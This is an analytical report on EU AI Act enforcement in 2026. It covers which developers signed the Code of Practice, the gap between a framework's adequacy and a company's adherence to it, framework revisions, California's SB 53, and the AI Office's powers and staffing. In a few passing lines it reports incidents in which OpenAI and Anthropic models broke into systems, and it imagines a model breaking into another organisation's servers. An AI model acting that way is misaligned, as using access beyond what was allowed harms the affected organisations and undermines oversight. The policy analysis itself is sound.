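Neither company had changed its position on the Code by September 2026. The Commission's list of signatories still showed xAI under the safety chapter only and did not include Meta.

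Reports that Meta had signed an EU code in July 2026 concern a different one, the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content, which covers the marking and labelling of AI-generated text, images, audio and video under Article 50 of the Act. In *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, Reinisch (2026) presented the decision as a continuation of Meta's labelling work since February 2024. According to PPC Land, he also warned against labels that overwhelm people and add regulatory complexity for companies. PPC Land rightly says that Meta could accept this code and reject the general-purpose AI code "without contradiction".

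The European Commission (2026) lists Meta among the signatories of the labelling code, but not xAI, which signed part of the 2025 Code. Meta evidently has no objection in principle to voluntary codes that the Commission endorses, so it must have refused the 2025 Code for reasons specific to that code or to its timing.

Meta's refusal matters more now than it did in 2025 because its models have improved. In October 2026 it released Muse Wonder, which it says matches ChatGPT and Claude on coding and professional work. Constantin (2026), in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*, notes that Meta published no benchmarks to support this claim, its third of the kind that year. Contrary to what the article suggests, Meta's most important duties under the AI Act don't depend on whether it publishes the model's weights, because the open-source exemption doesn't cover models with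 systemic risk. If Muse Wonder is as capable as Meta says, it is almost certainly such a model, and the Commission can now demand evidence that Meta's own methods satisfy Article 55.

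## What a published framework can show about compliance

The Commission can demand evidence from Meta and every other developer, but most readers have only the published frameworks. These are good evidence of what a company has promised, much weaker evidence of whether the promises are sufficient, and almost no evidence of whether the company keeps them.

### Adherence and adequacy

Measure 1.3 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* distinguishes a Framework's adequacy from the company's adherence to it. A Framework is adequate if its processes and measures are appropriate for the systemic risks of the company's models. Adherence means that the company does what it promised in the Framework.

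A developer can adhere to an inadequate Framework or fail to adhere to an adequate one. Suppose a developer promises to test each new model's hacking abilities for two days, and always does so. It adheres to its Framework, but two days is probably inadequate. Another developer promises 20 business days of testing but stops after 12 to meet a launch date. Its Framework may be adequate, but the developer has not adhered to it. An outside reader could find the two-day limit in the first developer's published framework, but could not tell from the second's that testing ended early.

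A signatory must assess the adequacy of its framework and its adherence to it at least every 12 months, starting from when it places a model on the market. It must do so sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think either has materially weakened or soon will. The Code's examples include serious incidents and near misses that suggest a model's risks are unacceptable. A company that released a model on 1 October 2025 would have to do an assessment by 1 October 2026, but if the model broke into another organisation's servers in July 2026, the company would probably have to begin then.

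To assess adequacy, the company must consider how it expects to develop and sell its models over the next 12 months. To assess adherence, it must record every departure from the Framework since the last assessment, with the reasons, and plan remedies if more departures are likely. That record would be the best single piece of evidence on adherence, although it is self-reported. Under Measure 1.4, the AI Office gets the Framework and its updates, but the measure doesn't mention the assessment, so the Office may have to ask for it.

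Each update to the Framework needs a version number, a date and a changelog that explains how and why the company changed the Framework. METR's (2025) example framework includes headings for the assessment and the changelog.

Some developers let outsiders check whether they follow their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues found that G42 promised annual external audits of its compliance. Anthropic limited its roughly annual outside review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Such a reviewer could confirm that Anthropic had written a required report but could not judge whether the report's conclusions were right.

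Vague promises are hard to check even with full access. If a company says only that it "may consider" pausing development, it keeps its word whether or not it pauses. Stelling and colleagues found such language in most of the twelve frameworks. They concluded that the frameworks work better for improving a company's own risk management than for holding the company to account.

Outsiders sometimes find that a company has broken a safety commitment. The Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks companies' safety policies, reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that companies tend not to keep commitments that conflict with releasing a model. But it can find only breaches that leave public evidence, so its work can't show how often companies keep their commitments.

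A published framework can reveal little about a developer's conduct. According to Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not submit a report the AI Act required about a May 2026 incident. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework that same month, but nobody could have learned from it that the report was missing.

### How frameworks changed after the Code

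Five leading developers have published new or revised frameworks since July 2025:

| Company | Document | Link to the Code | Stronger | Weaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Risk Management Framework, August 2025 | Inferred from timing | Numerical thresholds | Unclear |
| Google DeepMind | Version 3.0, September 2025 | Inferred from timing and content | Covers manipulation and misalignment | Takes competitors' conduct into account |
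| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0, February 2026 | Named, but as a matter for other documents | Regular risk reports | Promise to pause alone |
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Named directly | Risk tiers in the Code's format | None clear in this document |
| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework, version 2, by July 2026 | Inferred; Meta has not signed | Covers loss of control | Promise to pause |

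OpenAI draws the clearest link between its framework and the Code. In *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), published two days before the Commission's enforcement powers began, OpenAI wrote that its new framework "explains how our safety and security practices align with emerging legal requirements", including the Code. This wording presents OpenAI's practices as already matching the Code rather than changing because of it. The post also lists practices that predate the Code, such as system cards and the Preparedness Framework. The Code clearly shaped the new document, but the post doesn't establish that the Code changed what OpenAI does.

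Anthropic keeps its legal duties separate from its main policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy. It describes version 3.0 of that policy as a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. When it announced the new version, Anthropic said it addresses the requirements of California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's codes in other public documents, including its Frontier Compliance Framework. Anthropic therefore did not give the Code as its reason for weakening its promise to pause.

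GovAI thought it better for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it wouldn't follow. It also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Both points are reasonable. A company that removes a commitment it would have broken adheres better to its framework, but the framework may become less adequate.

Frequent revision also makes it harder to check whether a developer followed its framework. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, less than five months after version 3.0. Someone judging a release from that spring would first have to find out which version applied at the time.

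Google DeepMind added manipulation and misalignment to its framework about ten weeks after the Code appeared, but the revised framework was vaguer about who is responsible. Version 2.0 had named the company's AGI Safety Council. Stelling and colleagues, who scored the revised framework, found only a reference to "appropriate corporate governance bodies". In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute still found it unclear which internal body could halt a deployment independently of senior executives.

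Meta's newer framework has more detail on identifying risks and modelling threats, according to the institute. Meta had not committed to these changes under the Code.

xAI finalised its framework within weeks of signing the safety chapter. The Future of Life Institute credited it in December 2025 with numerical thresholds but noted that xAI didn't specify what would happen if a model crossed one. By July 2026, the institute considered the thresholds "effectively non-binding" because no procedure connected them to decisions about release. xAI could therefore release a model that had crossed a threshold without breaking its framework. In the institute's 2026 grades for safety frameworks, xAI received a D, below Meta's C-, even though only xAI had signed the safety chapter.

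### Fuller frameworks, weaker promises

Google DeepMind and xAI both revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were studying them. The researchers found that some revisions made commitments less specific or less firm without a clear justification. They caution that a company may weaken its public wording while strengthening its internal practice. Without a changelog that gives reasons, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is making a sensible correction or backing away from a commitment.

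The changelog the Code requires should solve this problem for the AI Office, but signatories can choose whether to publish it in full. Anthropic's public changelog, for instance, explains why the company dropped its numerical safety buffer in 2024, so readers can assess the explanation.

The Future of Life Institute reached a similar view of the industry in July 2026, using evidence collected up to 3 June. It found that the five developers had published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, but said these had "weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits or clear authority over decisions.

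A framework with these weaknesses could still satisfy parts of the Code. The Code requires measurable risk tiers, but a company can describe a measurable ability in words. It also doesn't require an independent audit of the whole framework. Unclear authority is more likely to fall short of the Code, because a signatory must describe who is responsible for assessing and reducing risk.

The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally as their models approached dangerous thresholds. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interpreted this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a lasting replacement.

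That reading fits Meta better than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. As signatories, those three have agreed under Measure 4.2 not to proceed with a model whose risks are unacceptable. Meta has made no such commitment under the Code. The protection this commitment provides depends on each company's criteria for acceptable risk, but a company can't remove it by changing its voluntary policy.

### The Code or California's law?

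California's SB 53 might also explain these revisions. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Its duty to publish a framework also covers models that developers use only internally. Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it remains unclear what counts as a violation.

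*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the law as leaving companies to devise their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while giving public bodies ways to verify their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar approaches.

Under SB 53, breaking a promise can lead to a fine, so a cautious lawyer may prefer a vague promise. Vagueness is riskier under the Code, because the company must also show that its Framework is adequate. SB 53 could therefore explain some weaker wording, but there is little direct evidence that it does. Anthropic gave a different reason for dropping its promise to pause.

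The dates of a few revisions help to show whether the Code or SB 53 influenced them. xAI and Google DeepMind published their 2025 revisions before Newsom signed SB 53, so the Code is the more likely influence. But the bill was already before the legislature, and the companies may have been preparing for it. Revisions made in 2026 could be responses to either.

The content is more informative:

| Feature | Required by | Where it appeared |
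|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation as a covered risk | The Code | Google DeepMind, OpenAI and later Anthropic |
| Loss of control as a covered risk | Both | Meta's version 2 |
| Rules for models used inside the company | Both, but more explicit in SB 53 | Google DeepMind |
| A published framework | SB 53; the Code requires at most a summary | Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework |

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers weapons, cyberattacks and other serious crimes by a model, and models that evade control, but not mass manipulation. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and appears to have added manipulation to it later. The Code is a much better explanation for that addition than SB 53 is.

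Even this evidence has limits, because Google DeepMind was doing its own research on manipulation and might have added the risk anyway. Anthropic also says that the principles in companies' voluntary frameworks helped to inform these laws, so a passage that matches the Code may have begun as a company's own idea.

The Code probably explains most of the new coverage of manipulation and the wording of OpenAI's risk definitions. SB 53 explains why Anthropic published a separate compliance framework when it did. For most other changes, the public evidence doesn't show which of the two was responsible.

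### What the AI Office can see

Until August 2026, the AI Office could only engage with developers informally, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. It can now compel them to respond. The European Commission still prefers "technical compliance dialogues" and reserves its formal powers for cases where those talks are insufficient. A company may therefore correct a weakness at the Office's request without the public finding out.

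The formal powers go well beyond what a reader can do with a published framework:

| Power | Article of the AI Act | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Request documents and information | 91 | Checking the company's records against its promises |
| Evaluate a model | 92 | Checking the company's test results independently |
| Require corrective measures | 93 | Ordering stronger safeguards, or restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model |
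| Impose fines | 101 | Penalising a breach or a failure to cooperate |

Suppose a developer's framework says that it tests its safeguards after every major update and that its filter blocks 99% of harmful requests. An outside reader would have only these claims to go on. The Office could request the test records and find that the developer had skipped the tests after the last two updates, which would be a failure of adherence. It could also test the model itself and find that the filter blocked only 90%. If the remaining risk was serious enough, it could require a better filter.

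Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The higher figure applies, so €15 million sets the maximum only for companies with turnover below €500 million.

The powers are less certain for a model that a company is still testing. The Commission told Soares that the duties apply from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. But Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, pointed out that the Act is product legislation, built around placing products on the market. An order to withdraw a model has little effect if the model isn't on the market yet. The Office can still ask about the company's procedures, and Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin suggested that the Office check whether signatories are keeping their commitments under the Code.

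### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that each was called a "Simple request for information". Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how companies prevent people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. All four questions are about what companies actually do, which a published framework can't establish.

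It isn't clear how many companies had to answer them. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia had received requests, but Euractiv connected that number to questions about copyright. Virkkunen did not name the recipients, and said that some developers had not received a request because the Commission was already in close contact with them. Not receiving a request would therefore not mean that the Office was satisfied with a company.

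A company that ignores a request can receive a second one and then a fine. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about their models' break-ins. By early December, the Commission was still assessing both companies' replies and had announced no fine or corrective order.

The Commission had publicly claimed more than these results support. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on 11 September the Commission's spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. "Enforceable" would have been more accurate. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute called the requests a necessary first step but not enough to enforce the Act.

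### Whether the Office can judge what it receives

Critics doubt that the Office has enough staff. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit responsible for these powers had 36 staff in July 2026. The experts who drafted the safety chapter had called for 100 in the AI safety unit and 200 across the teams implementing the Act. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, believes that the legal powers are sufficient but that the Office needs more resources, expertise and political support.

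The Commission replies that it has built the structures and skills it needs. It can also draw on a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. It has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which could be especially useful for detecting broken promises that don't show up in any document.

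A rough calculation suggests that, with 36 staff, the Office could read every report but would have to choose carefully which models to test. Suppose each works 220 days a year, and 20 of them only read reports. If the Office received two reports a year on each of 33 models, Prović's estimate for 2025, those 20 could spend about 67 working days on each report. If the other 16 only tested models, and testing a model took three people 20 days for each of the four specified risks, they could test about 15 of the 33 models a year. Outside experts would help, but a proposal from Hungary to place EU safety teams inside the leading companies would require many more staff.

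Another criticism is that the Office has to judge companies by their own definitions. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that developers still largely decide what counts as safe, what makes a test conclusive and when to stop testing. She argues that extra experts would not solve this if they still graded models against the companies' standards. She proposes a public list of these choices that follows the stages of the Code, from identifying risks to monitoring after release. Companies would have to explain each choice, but the Office would not tell them what to choose.

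The Code already gives the Office some grounds for rejecting a company's definitions. A Framework must be state-of-the-art and appropriate for the risks, and the Office can run its own tests instead of accepting the company's scores. Martino Lena is right that testing has limits. A test might show that a model scores 63% on a set of hacking challenges, but it can't show that a risk tier should begin at 60%.

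However, the Office can compare signatories' unredacted Frameworks, which no outside reader can do. If five companies' cyber tiers started at scores of around 60% on similar tests and a sixth company's started at 90%, the Office could ask the sixth to justify the difference.
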